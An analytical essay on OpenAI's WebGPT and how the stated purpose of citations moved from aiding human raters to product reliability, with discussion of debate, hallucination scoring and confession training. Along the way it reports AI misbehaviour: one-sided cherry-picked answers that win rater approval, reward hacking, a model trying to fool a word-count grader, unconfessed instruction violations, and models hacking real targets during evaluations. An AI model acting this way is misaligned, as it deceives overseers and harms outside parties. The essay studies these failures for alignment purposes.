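Nakano and colleagues hoped that references would improve raters' judgments. In their acknowledgements, they thank the alignment researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for suggesting the project. They don't explain why the two suggested it, but Jacob Hilton, one of the project's four leaders, later wrote that he had wanted to explore scalable oversight and truthfulness. In *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an interview with the science writer Chris Patrick, he explained that if people can't tell whether an answer is true, they can't give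 the model useful feedback, and it will go on making the same mistakes.

### Support is easier to judge than truth

Suppose an answer claims that people who took a herbal tablet fell asleep 12 minutes sooner. To judge the claim without a citation, a rater would have to find the research and understand its methods. If the answer comes with a passage from a trial report, the rater only has to check that the passage gives the figure and that the source is reliable.

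Nakano and colleagues expected raters to be more accurate when judging whether sources support an answer than when judging whether it is true, because raters are better able to check support. They also expected raters to agree more often, because researchers can write a clearer procedure for checking support than for checking truth.

Less noisy ratings save a lot of work. In a hypothetical example, each rater picks the more accurate of two answers 75% of the time with references and 60% of the time without them. If the raters' errors are independent, a majority of three raters with references will be right about 84% of the time. Matching that without references takes 25 raters. At ten minutes per comparison, the three raters would spend half an hour in total, while the 25 would spend more than four hours.

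Extra raters help only if their errors are independent. If a misleading passage fools most people who read it, a larger panel will choose the wrong answer more reliably.

The WebGPT study did not measure how much references helped its raters, since it reported no agreement rate for the same task without references. In some later experiments, citations made users less likely to accept wrong answers, which is encouraging. But those experiments tested finished systems, whereas a rater's judgments also change the model being judged.

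### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), Hilton explained why he thought this work mattered for much more capable systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) He proposed building language models that are as useful as the best of their time but rarely state *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have identified as such.

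Hilton classed these statements as alignment failures because the model could avoid the falsehood, and people want it to, but it doesn't. If the model had no way to get the answer right, it is a capability failure. GPT-3's wrong answer to 1,241 × 123 was probably a capability failure. Its claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck looks more like negligence, since its training data very likely also contained pages that call this a superstition.

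Some errors that a model can't avoid without web access become negligence once it has a browser, because it could have looked up the answer. One example is missing that a grant scheme closed last month.

Hilton made a different point about retrieval, that a new capability can make new kinds of supervision possible. WebGPT's ability to find web pages, for example, also gave raters something to check. He accepted that some effort would therefore go into making models more capable, as long as this did not become the main aim.

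Hilton's tentative target for a text assistant was that no more than 0.1% of its unhedged claims would be negligent falsehoods, and that nine out of ten AI researchers would fail to elicit one within ten exchanges of messages. OpenAI's grader found errors in 4.5% of the claims that GPT-5 thinking made with browsing on. A model with that error rate would meet the first part of the target only if no more than about one in 45 of its errors was negligent, and OpenAI did not report how many were. Hilton thought that future models could meet the target with WebGPT's methods plus some form of debate and adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail).

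Hilton told Patrick that most of WebGPT's benefit was practice. He called it a "warm-up", meaning a project that is achievable within a few years and resembles the later problem. In both, rare failures matter, the system has to compete with less careful rivals, and human approval is an inadequate goal. The lessons carry over only if later systems are similar enough. Hilton thought his case was strongest if AI that transforms society was around 10 to 40 years away, arrived gradually and used techniques resembling modern deep learning.

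Hilton also mentioned *sandwiching*, a more direct way to study supervision. Typically, people without expertise try to get good answers from a model on a specialist subject, and experts then score the results. Researchers could run this experiment with and without references to measure the benefit that the WebGPT team had to assume.

### Two trials out of ten

Now suppose researchers have tested the herbal tablet in ten trials of similar size and quality. Eight found no effect, and two found that people fell asleep sooner. A user asks whether the tablet works, and the model replies that it helps people fall asleep. It describes the two positive trials accurately and links to both.

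Both pages exist and contain passages that support the statements, and the model may have based its answer on them. Citation recall and precision are both 100%. A rater who follows WebGPT's instructions will find a direct answer with no unsupported information or citation errors. The answer is still misleading because it omits the eight trials that found no effect. Those trials don't prove that the tablet is useless, since a small trial can miss a small effect, but they make the confident conclusion unjustified.

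The rater misses the problem because contractors don't have to research claims themselves, a rule that also makes the job manageable. A rater who doesn't search will learn of the eight trials only if the other answer in the pair mentions them. Nakano and colleagues could have asked raters to judge whether the sources were a fair selection, but that would have required the research that references were supposed to spare them.

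A model can end up answering like this without anything resembling an intention to deceive. Suppose that one in twenty of its answers mentions only the favourable trials, and that the reward model gives those answers the highest scores because raters tend to like a clear conclusion. The chance that a batch of 64 contains at least one of them is

`1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96%`

Best-of-64 would therefore nearly always pick a one-sided answer, although the model rarely writes one.

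Better searching makes the problem worse, because a model that finds more studies can find accurate citations for more false conclusions. For example, if a useless tablet has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial, the chance of at least two positive results is about 9% in ten trials and 60% in forty. A more capable model may also be better at predicting which sources will convince a rater.

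Whether training on human feedback produces a misleading model depends on how hard it is to mislead the raters compared with answering well, and on how well they can tell the difference. If a well-known review covers all ten trials, a fair answer is easy to write and the rater may already know the conclusion. The risk is greatest when a fair summary takes a lot of work and a one-sided summary looks just as good to the rater.

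### How far WebGPT's own behaviour supports the worry

Nakano and colleagues reported early signs of cherry-picking, citing WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. Their small experiment with leading questions only partly supports this. The wording seemed to affect accuracy, but they found no clear evidence that it changed whether WebGPT affirmed or rejected a false belief.

A leading question can also distort an answer without cherry-picking. A search for why the government faked the moon landing will probably bring up pages by people who believe it did, and the model can only quote pages it has opened. The researchers checked whether the answers were accurate, but did not compare the sources WebGPT cited with the ones it passed over.

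A more direct test would give a model a fixed set of documents, such as reports of the ten trials, and record which ones it cites before and after training on human feedback. If the trained model more often cited only the two positive trials, and raters preferred those answers, the experiment would have shown the process that the WebGPT researchers feared.

### Debate as a remedy

OpenAI wrote in its announcement of WebGPT that citing sources would eventually not be enough for judging factual accuracy, and that it hoped to reduce the problem with methods like debate. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate in 2018. In a debate, two models, or two copies of one model, argue for different answers, a person judges which made the better case, and training rewards the winner.

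In the tablet example, one debater would cite the two positive trials, and the other could win by citing the eight that its opponent left out. The judge doesn't have to search for the missing evidence, because training rewards the opposing model for finding it. Nakano and colleagues described this as a simple case of using a model to help people evaluate its own work.

The rules of the debate affect how well this works. If each side may quote only two passages, the judge will see two positive trials and two negative ones, and may conclude that the evidence is evenly split. The second debater would do better to quote a review of all ten trials. The judge also has to understand why eight trials outweigh two of the same quality. If neither debater finds the eight trials, the judge is no better off than a rater with a single answer.

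*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debates in which two language models argued over several rounds for different answers to a question about a text the judge could not read. The models could quote from the text, and software marked the quotes that actually appeared in it. The researchers also ran debates with the answers swapped, so that a judge's preference for the first speaker would not distort the results. They reported that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers.

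That is encouraging, because more persuasive models could have fooled people more often. But a single text is an easier setting than the web, because both debaters have all the evidence and one of the two answers is correct. On the web, debaters would also have to find the evidence and argue about which sources to trust, and some questions have no known answer.

OpenAI's accounts of how it trained ChatGPT search and deep research don't mention debate.

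### Reinforcement learning on the internet

Some people concerned about AI risk thought OpenAI should not have built WebGPT. In 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, described it as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and said this was about the worst direction for AI in terms of immediate risks.

Habryka worried that others would repeat WebGPT's approach with stronger models, though he did not think that connecting GPT-3 to the web was dangerous in itself. He argued that actions on the web can have permanent effects and are hard to supervise, and that a model that learns to win human approval through such a wide range of actions may become more strategic and more deceptive.

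His label fits only part of the project, because the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their final models. Christiano replied that the training depended on human evaluations of answers or browsing, not on long-term consequences on the internet.

Christiano also thought that withholding web access was a poor way to make AI safer. In his view, a model smart enough to be dangerous with a browser would very likely be dangerous without one, so developers would do better to give useful tools to less capable models. He considered the added risk from WebGPT tiny, and said he would feel very differently if the project accounted for more than, say, 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka suggested 1% as a more reasonable starting estimate, since he believed the project occupied 4% to 5% of OpenAI's research staff.

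Much of that tenfold gap comes from what each of them counted. Christiano counted only direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing them to the public. He accepted that including indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, would move his estimate back towards the project's share of the company's work.

Christiano also saw a benefit in finding failures early. He argued that examples of reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) in a successor to WebGPT would do a lot to reduce risk, with almost no direct downside.

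Zhang and colleagues have since found such an example in a search agent, which learned to collect irrelevant evidence when they dropped one condition from its citation reward. The failure harmed nobody and showed the researchers which condition the reward needed. Later work also supports Habryka's concern about the training method. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that reinforcement learning may teach models to be more persistent and perhaps to think about how people evaluate them, which would make them more likely to exploit flaws in the scoring.

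Early examples of failure are most useful if the dangerous failures will look like them. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Hilton listed WebGPT among the alignment research that showed OpenAI was working on models beyond human supervision. A commenter objected that alignment problems "look fine early on, and go wrong later", and that training on human feedback selects for hiding them. Others thought that some warning signs would appear in time. With cherry-picking, for example, a clumsy case, such as a quote from an obvious crank, gives researchers something to study, but a skilful case would pass the rater's checks and go into the training data as a success.

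### Whether WebGPT sped up AI

Habryka also objected that WebGPT had done more than almost any other research he had seen to bring powerful AI closer. He expected browsing to make language models much more commercially valuable, which would attract money and researchers.

Christiano answered that almost all of the acceleration came from products that generate revenue and hype, or directly from training more powerful models. He thought the best argument against WebGPT was that it was an appealing thing to do with AI and might draw more people into the area. He could imagine that publishing it had done more harm than good, but did not believe it had. Another participant noted that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with access to a search engine six months earlier. That system was more limited because it could retrieve documents for a query but not click on links.

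A few months after this exchange, OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton had spent the first half of 2022 developing a chat version of WebGPT, which he handed to his colleague John Schulman when he left the company and which eventually became ChatGPT. The researcher had been promised final approval of anything published, so Hilton presumably accepted this account.

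If it is right, it strengthens Habryka's case on Christiano's own terms, because ChatGPT was the kind of product that brings in revenue and investment. But the article doesn't specify what ChatGPT kept from WebGPT, and ChatGPT had no web access when it launched. OpenAI also had other models trained on human feedback by then, so it might have released a similar chatbot without WebGPT. A former employee commented on Hilton's post that OpenAI as a whole had meaningfully accelerated AI, "a significant cost that the organization did not adequately consider", but did not single out WebGPT.

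Hilton had also considered the objection that someone else would have done similar work anyway. This objection partly conflicts with Habryka's charge, because if another laboratory would soon have built the same system, WebGPT did little to speed up AI or to help alignment. Hilton replied that his project had distinctive features, and that he would not have expected researchers who cared only about capability to put nearly as much effort into human feedback.

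Several of OpenAI's competitors now offer cited browsing, so some version would probably have arrived without WebGPT. OpenAI's account of deep research also supports Hilton's reply, because it describes automatic grading and doesn't mention raters reading references. But this is a problem for his larger case, because human feedback on referenced answers was WebGPT's main contribution to supervision, and it is the part with the least evidence in the later product.

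Hilton admitted that truthful models would be economically valuable and could therefore increase investment in larger ones. He didn't consider this a major concern but thought it called for particular care over what to publish and release.

### Letting models out of the box

Hilton addressed the worry that research like his would encourage developers to let AI "out of the box", meaning to let it act on the outside world. He argued that models need less access to cause harm as they improve, so restrictions would have to be severe to make much difference, and this would greatly hinder research. He preferred to study the risks while models were weak, so that laboratories could learn to assess and monitor them.

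Habryka thought this reasoning was backwards. He replied that if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, that is a reason to restrict access tightly, and OpenAI should accept the drawbacks. He also thought partial restrictions could help, for example by making it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people.

The two might have agreed more about training on tasks that require real-world side effects. Hilton called this a bright line and advised developers to think carefully before crossing it. ChatGPT can now fill in booking forms and edit documents on websites, but these features don't show whether OpenAI let its models change real websites during training.

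Hilton also discussed the argument that early habits of open access would be dangerous if AI reached a point where it could do serious damage but could not yet escape from a sealed test environment. He did not find this persuasive in early 2022, though he asked for a better version of the argument.

Events in 2026 make that scenario easier to take seriously. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Claude models began hacking outside systems on three occasions during evaluations, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real targets during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning and planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI paused tool-using training of its most capable models that September.

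Habryka could cite these incidents as evidence that access matters, since tighter isolation might have kept the models away from real systems. Hilton could point out that the laboratories noticed the failures, changed their training and brought in outsiders, as he had hoped they would learn to do. But the stakes were no longer low, because the models had acted against real targets. The Anthropic incidents are better evidence about giving strong models internet access than about OpenAI's decision to build WebGPT in 2021, because they happened in tests of hacking, while WebGPT could only search, follow links and quote.

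## What reasons OpenAI gave for citations, 2021 to 2026

Hilton and Habryka debated WebGPT as alignment research, and OpenAI at first described WebGPT's citations in similar terms. After cited browsing became a ChatGPT feature, the company increasingly gave other reasons for the links.

OpenAI stated its reasons in the launch posts for WebGPT, the plugins, ChatGPT search and deep research. Several research and policy texts are also relevant. *Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022) sets out the company's plan for aligning future systems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models keep stating falsehoods, and *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a way to train models to report their own faults. The public Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company's models should behave, and *Inside our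 approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the thinking behind it.

| Date | Text | Stated purpose of citations, or the nearest statement about search or honesty |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT announcement | Citations make it easier for people to give feedback on factual accuracy |
| August 2022 | Alignment research plan | A model that browses and provides quotes and links helps people evaluate factual accuracy |
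| March 2023 | Plugin post | References let users check answers and give creators credit; research by models may help with "scalable alignment" |
| October 2024 | ChatGPT search launch | Links give users a way to learn more and help them discover publishers |
| February 2025 | Deep research launch | Citations make a report easy to refer to and verify |
| February 2025 | Deep research system card | Relying on search should reduce false statements |
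| September 2025 | Hallucination paper | Search reduces hallucinations, but tests still reward guessing |
| October 2025 | Model Spec | Citations, "when appropriate", support a fair account of different views |
| December 2025 | Confessions post | No purpose given for citations; models should report their own failures |
| March 2026 | Model Spec essay | Truthfulness is a default behaviour that users can rely on |

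The latest defence of cited browsing as an aid to alignment in this record dates from March 2023.

### Help for the people who judge the answers

In the WebGPT announcement, OpenAI justified citations as a way to help people give feedback, not as a service to readers. Its larger aim was to build "robustly truthful, general-purpose AI systems", and it considered human feedback and tools such as browsers a promising way to do so.

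In its alignment plan of August 2022, OpenAI proposed to train models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate AI systems, and eventually train models to do alignment research. The second step was for work that people can't judge unaided, where human feedback might teach a model to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI's main approach was recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate difficult tasks with help from other models.

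One of OpenAI's examples was a model that browsed the web and provided quotes and links, evidently WebGPT. Another model summarised books, and its chapter summaries helped evaluators who had not read a book judge a summary of the whole book. A third model criticised its own outputs. These examples are the clearest statement of the alignment justification in the record, because they include WebGPT among the tools for supervising models on work that people can't easily judge.

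OpenAI's evidence that these tools helped people supervise models was stronger for the critic than for the browsing model. People who had help from the critic found 50% more flaws on average in answers to a summarization task, and the critic still helped when humans had deliberately written plausible but wrong summaries. For the browsing model, OpenAI reported only that people already preferred its outputs to human answers on simple questions, which doesn't show that they judged the answers any more accurately.

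OpenAI also hoped that future versions of WebGPT could become part of an alignment research assistant, along with InstructGPT (its instruction-following model) and Codex (its programming model). None of the three was capable enough yet. The company believed that people could evaluate research more easily than produce it, so models might eventually do most of the research and people would review it. Such an assistant wouldn't need unrestricted internet access.

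OpenAI acknowledged that an assistant's biases could spread to the evaluations it helped with. For example, if a browsing model tends to miss studies in other languages, evaluators who rely on its references will tend to miss them too.

### The plugin post gave both justifications

In March 2023, OpenAI wrote that references let users check an answer, while its remark about alignment concerned "thorough and interpretable research" by models. "Interpretable" probably refers to the visible record of searches, pages and citations, but OpenAI did not explain how that record would help anyone align a model. It also did not describe an experiment or a plan to collect raters' judgments of the references.

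The remark is still important because OpenAI published it in a product announcement. The company was willing to mention alignment to ordinary users when it thought a feature was relevant to it.

### Fresh answers, publishers and verified reports

Nineteen months later, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, its reasons for citing sources were almost entirely practical. It promised quick, timely answers on subjects such as sport, news and the weather, and described links as a way for users to learn more and for publishers to reach more people. It didn't mention hallucinations or suggest using the links to check an answer, so even the reliability justification was weaker than in the plugin post.

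When OpenAI launched deep research, it again gave checking as a reason for citations. It said every report had clear citations and a summary of the model's thinking, which would make the information easy to verify. It also said the model could cite specific sentences or passages. According to the system card, a second model, o3-mini, writes this summary, so users don't see the original reasoning.

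OpenAI also gave a research motive in the launch post. It wrote that a system must be able to combine existing knowledge before it can create new knowledge, and called deep research a significant step towards AGI. This is a reason to make models more capable, but not to expect people to supervise them better.

In the deep research system card, OpenAI listed hallucination as a risk and said that the tool's heavy use of search was designed to reduce it. Training could also reward factual answers and discourage false ones. OpenAI had to adapt some of its safety tests because deep research's longer, more nuanced answers were harder to grade at scale. WebGPT's researchers had faced a similar difficulty and required references to make grading easier. The system card does not propose using deep research's citations for this purpose.

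It does give an example of another kind of supervision. Outside testers found false statements in the model's reasoning about which tools it could use. A citation check might have missed these, because it compares a statement in the finished report with a web page.

In its 2026 product texts, OpenAI still justifies citations on grounds of reliability. It offers the option of restricting deep research to trusted sites and advises users to open a source and check it. The results on factual errors in the GPT-6 Astra system card aren't enough to determine what OpenAI now thinks citations are for.

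### What search cannot fix

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge collection of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern. A person's name, for example, gives no clue to their birthday. The researchers prove a relation between producing false statements and failing to tell true statements from false ones. Leaving out some small correction terms, it is

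`rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of misclassified statements`

where ≳ means "at least roughly". A model that can't tell real birthdays from invented ones will therefore also produce invented ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, and they cite the WebGPT paper among the studies that show it. In 2021, OpenAI presented WebGPT mainly as a way to improve human feedback.

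Search doesn't solve the problem at the second stage, when developers refine the model and measure its progress. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy, even for a model with a browser.

Suppose a user asks when the heat pump scheme closes, and the model finds only a forum post that gives a date. The model is 60% confident that the date is right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, giving the date scores 0.6 on average, while answering "I don't know" scores zero. Because the post does give that date, the model can also cite it, and a reader might not realise that the answer is a guess.

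Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and deducting points for mistakes. If *t* is the required confidence and *p* is the chance that the answer is right, then

`average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)`

If the required confidence is 90%, each mistake loses 9 points. Giving the date from the forum post would now score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, so the model should answer "I don't know."

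OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, shows how much scoring matters by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy. If a point were deducted for each mistake, however, it would score −51 on 100 questions and GPT-5 thinking mini would score −4. The models might have answered differently if told about the penalty, but the calculation shows that a model can rank higher on accuracy while making nearly three times as many mistakes.

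OpenAI had used such a ranking in its marketing. The first benchmark in its deep research launch post was Humanity's Last Exam, which Kalai and colleagues list among the tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI concluded that accuracy will never reach 100%, however well a model searches, because nobody can determine the answers to some questions. But a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues call a model "aligned" if it signals its uncertainty correctly. They therefore treat honesty about uncertainty as an alignment goal, but they treat search only as a way to reduce errors.

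### Training models to confess

Three months after the hallucination paper, OpenAI presented a method intended for supervising models. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a *confession*, a separate report on how well the answer followed its instructions. The model lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce that reward.

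In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, which OpenAI interpreted as an attempt to trick the grader. The opening line was labeled 12 but had only 11 words. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it did so in half the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

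OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool. The answers received higher scores but became less accurate, while the confessions became more accurate. The company called the work a proof of concept because it had used relatively little data and computation.

Confessions and citations give a supervisor different information. In the herbal tablet example, a citation shows that one of the two favourable trials exists and what it found. A confession might reveal that the model had also read the eight unfavourable trials and left them out, which checking its citations would not show. But if the model never found those trials, it would have nothing to confess. OpenAI found that most failures to confess occurred when the model was confused or hadn't realised its mistake.

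OpenAI described confessions as part of a set of safety methods. The others it named were deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules; chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour; and the instruction hierarchy, which ranks a model's sources of instruction. Citations aren't on the list, although it ends with "and more".

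### Sources and honesty in the Model Spec

The October 2025 Model Spec covers citations in its rules on objectivity. When a subject has several sides, the model should describe the significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and provide citations when appropriate. It should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. One of the spec's example answers, about American students' SAT scores, is based on a web search and includes a citation.

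An answer about the herbal tablet that mentioned only the favourable trials would break the rule on proportion. OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts or selectively emphasising some views. WebGPT's researchers had warned of a similar problem, models cherry-picking sources. But a rule against selective evidence doesn't give a supervisor a way to detect it, and a model can produce a one-sided answer without having an agenda.

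OpenAI has also changed how it classifies factual accuracy since Hilton wrote that avoidable falsehoods were alignment failures. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's post about a 2025 version, lists factual accuracy among the "basic standards for competence". Honesty and objectivity are in another part of the Spec, "Seek the truth together". This only partly fits Hilton's distinction, since he wouldn't have called a false statement just a lack of competence if the model could easily have looked up the answer.

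In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that a model's truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks for it. The user can then see that the model has departed from its normal behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published the same day, presented tests that measure how closely models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI interpreted the results as broad improvements in alignment. The company therefore still counted honest behaviour as part of alignment and was testing for it directly.

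### Who worked on each version

The credits show some continuity from WebGPT to the first browser in ChatGPT. Hilton, Schulman and Christina Kim, three of the WebGPT paper's 18 authors, are among the 56 contributors credited in the plugin post. Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, another WebGPT author, wrote the 2022 alignment plan with Jan Leike. Schulman is the only WebGPT author on the ChatGPT search list, under "supporting leadership". The deep research post names none of the 18, but it also credits all o3 contributors without listing them.

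The product teams have more people in common. About a fifth of the people on the plugin list are also on the search list, and sixteen are on the deep research list. One of the sixteen, Isa Fulford, became a research lead for deep research. Alex Tachard Passos is on all three lists.

This could explain part of the change in OpenAI's reasons. People who had argued that references aid human feedback worked on the plugins, while most of those who built the later products had not written the WebGPT paper. The old justification could have disappeared from the launch posts without anyone deciding against it. But credits don't show what each person did or believed, and OpenAI signed each product post as a company.

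The hallucination post is more closely connected to deep research, as six of its nine contributors are on the deep research list, including Kalai, who is listed under safety systems. So some of the people who explained why search can't eliminate guessing had also worked on OpenAI's main research tool.

### Whether OpenAI abandoned the alignment justification

No text in the record states that OpenAI stopped believing citations could help with alignment. The case that it did depends mainly on silence, which is weak evidence in a launch post. Suppose a company that still held the belief would mention it in one launch post out of five, while a company that had abandoned it never would. Someone who began undecided and then read two silent posts would lower their estimate that the company still held the belief from 50% to 39%:

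`0.8² / (0.8² + 1) ≈ 39%`

The figures are invented, but they show why the posts on ChatGPT search and deep research can't settle the question.

OpenAI may have left research motives out of the ChatGPT search post because it was a product announcement, addressed to consumers and publishers. That explanation is less convincing for the deep research announcement, in which OpenAI included its hopes about AGI. The company had also mentioned alignment in the plugin post, another product announcement.

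The research texts of 2025 are better evidence of whether OpenAI still considered citations an important way to supervise models, because they are about honesty and supervision. The confessions post would have been a natural place to mention citations, but OpenAI instead named methods that examine the model's behaviour and reasoning. Its description of deep research's training also suggests that it no longer saw citations this way, because a model graded the responses.

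The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's work on supervision moved to other methods while citations became a product feature. The browsing model was one of several aids in the 2022 plan, so OpenAI could drop it and still pursue the same goal. OpenAI may also still use citations in human evaluations that it hasn't described.

The newer methods don't fully do what WebGPT's references were meant to do. Confessions and monitoring can help a supervisor find out whether a model followed its instructions or took a shortcut, but to know whether the herbal tablet works, the supervisor still needs evidence from outside the model.
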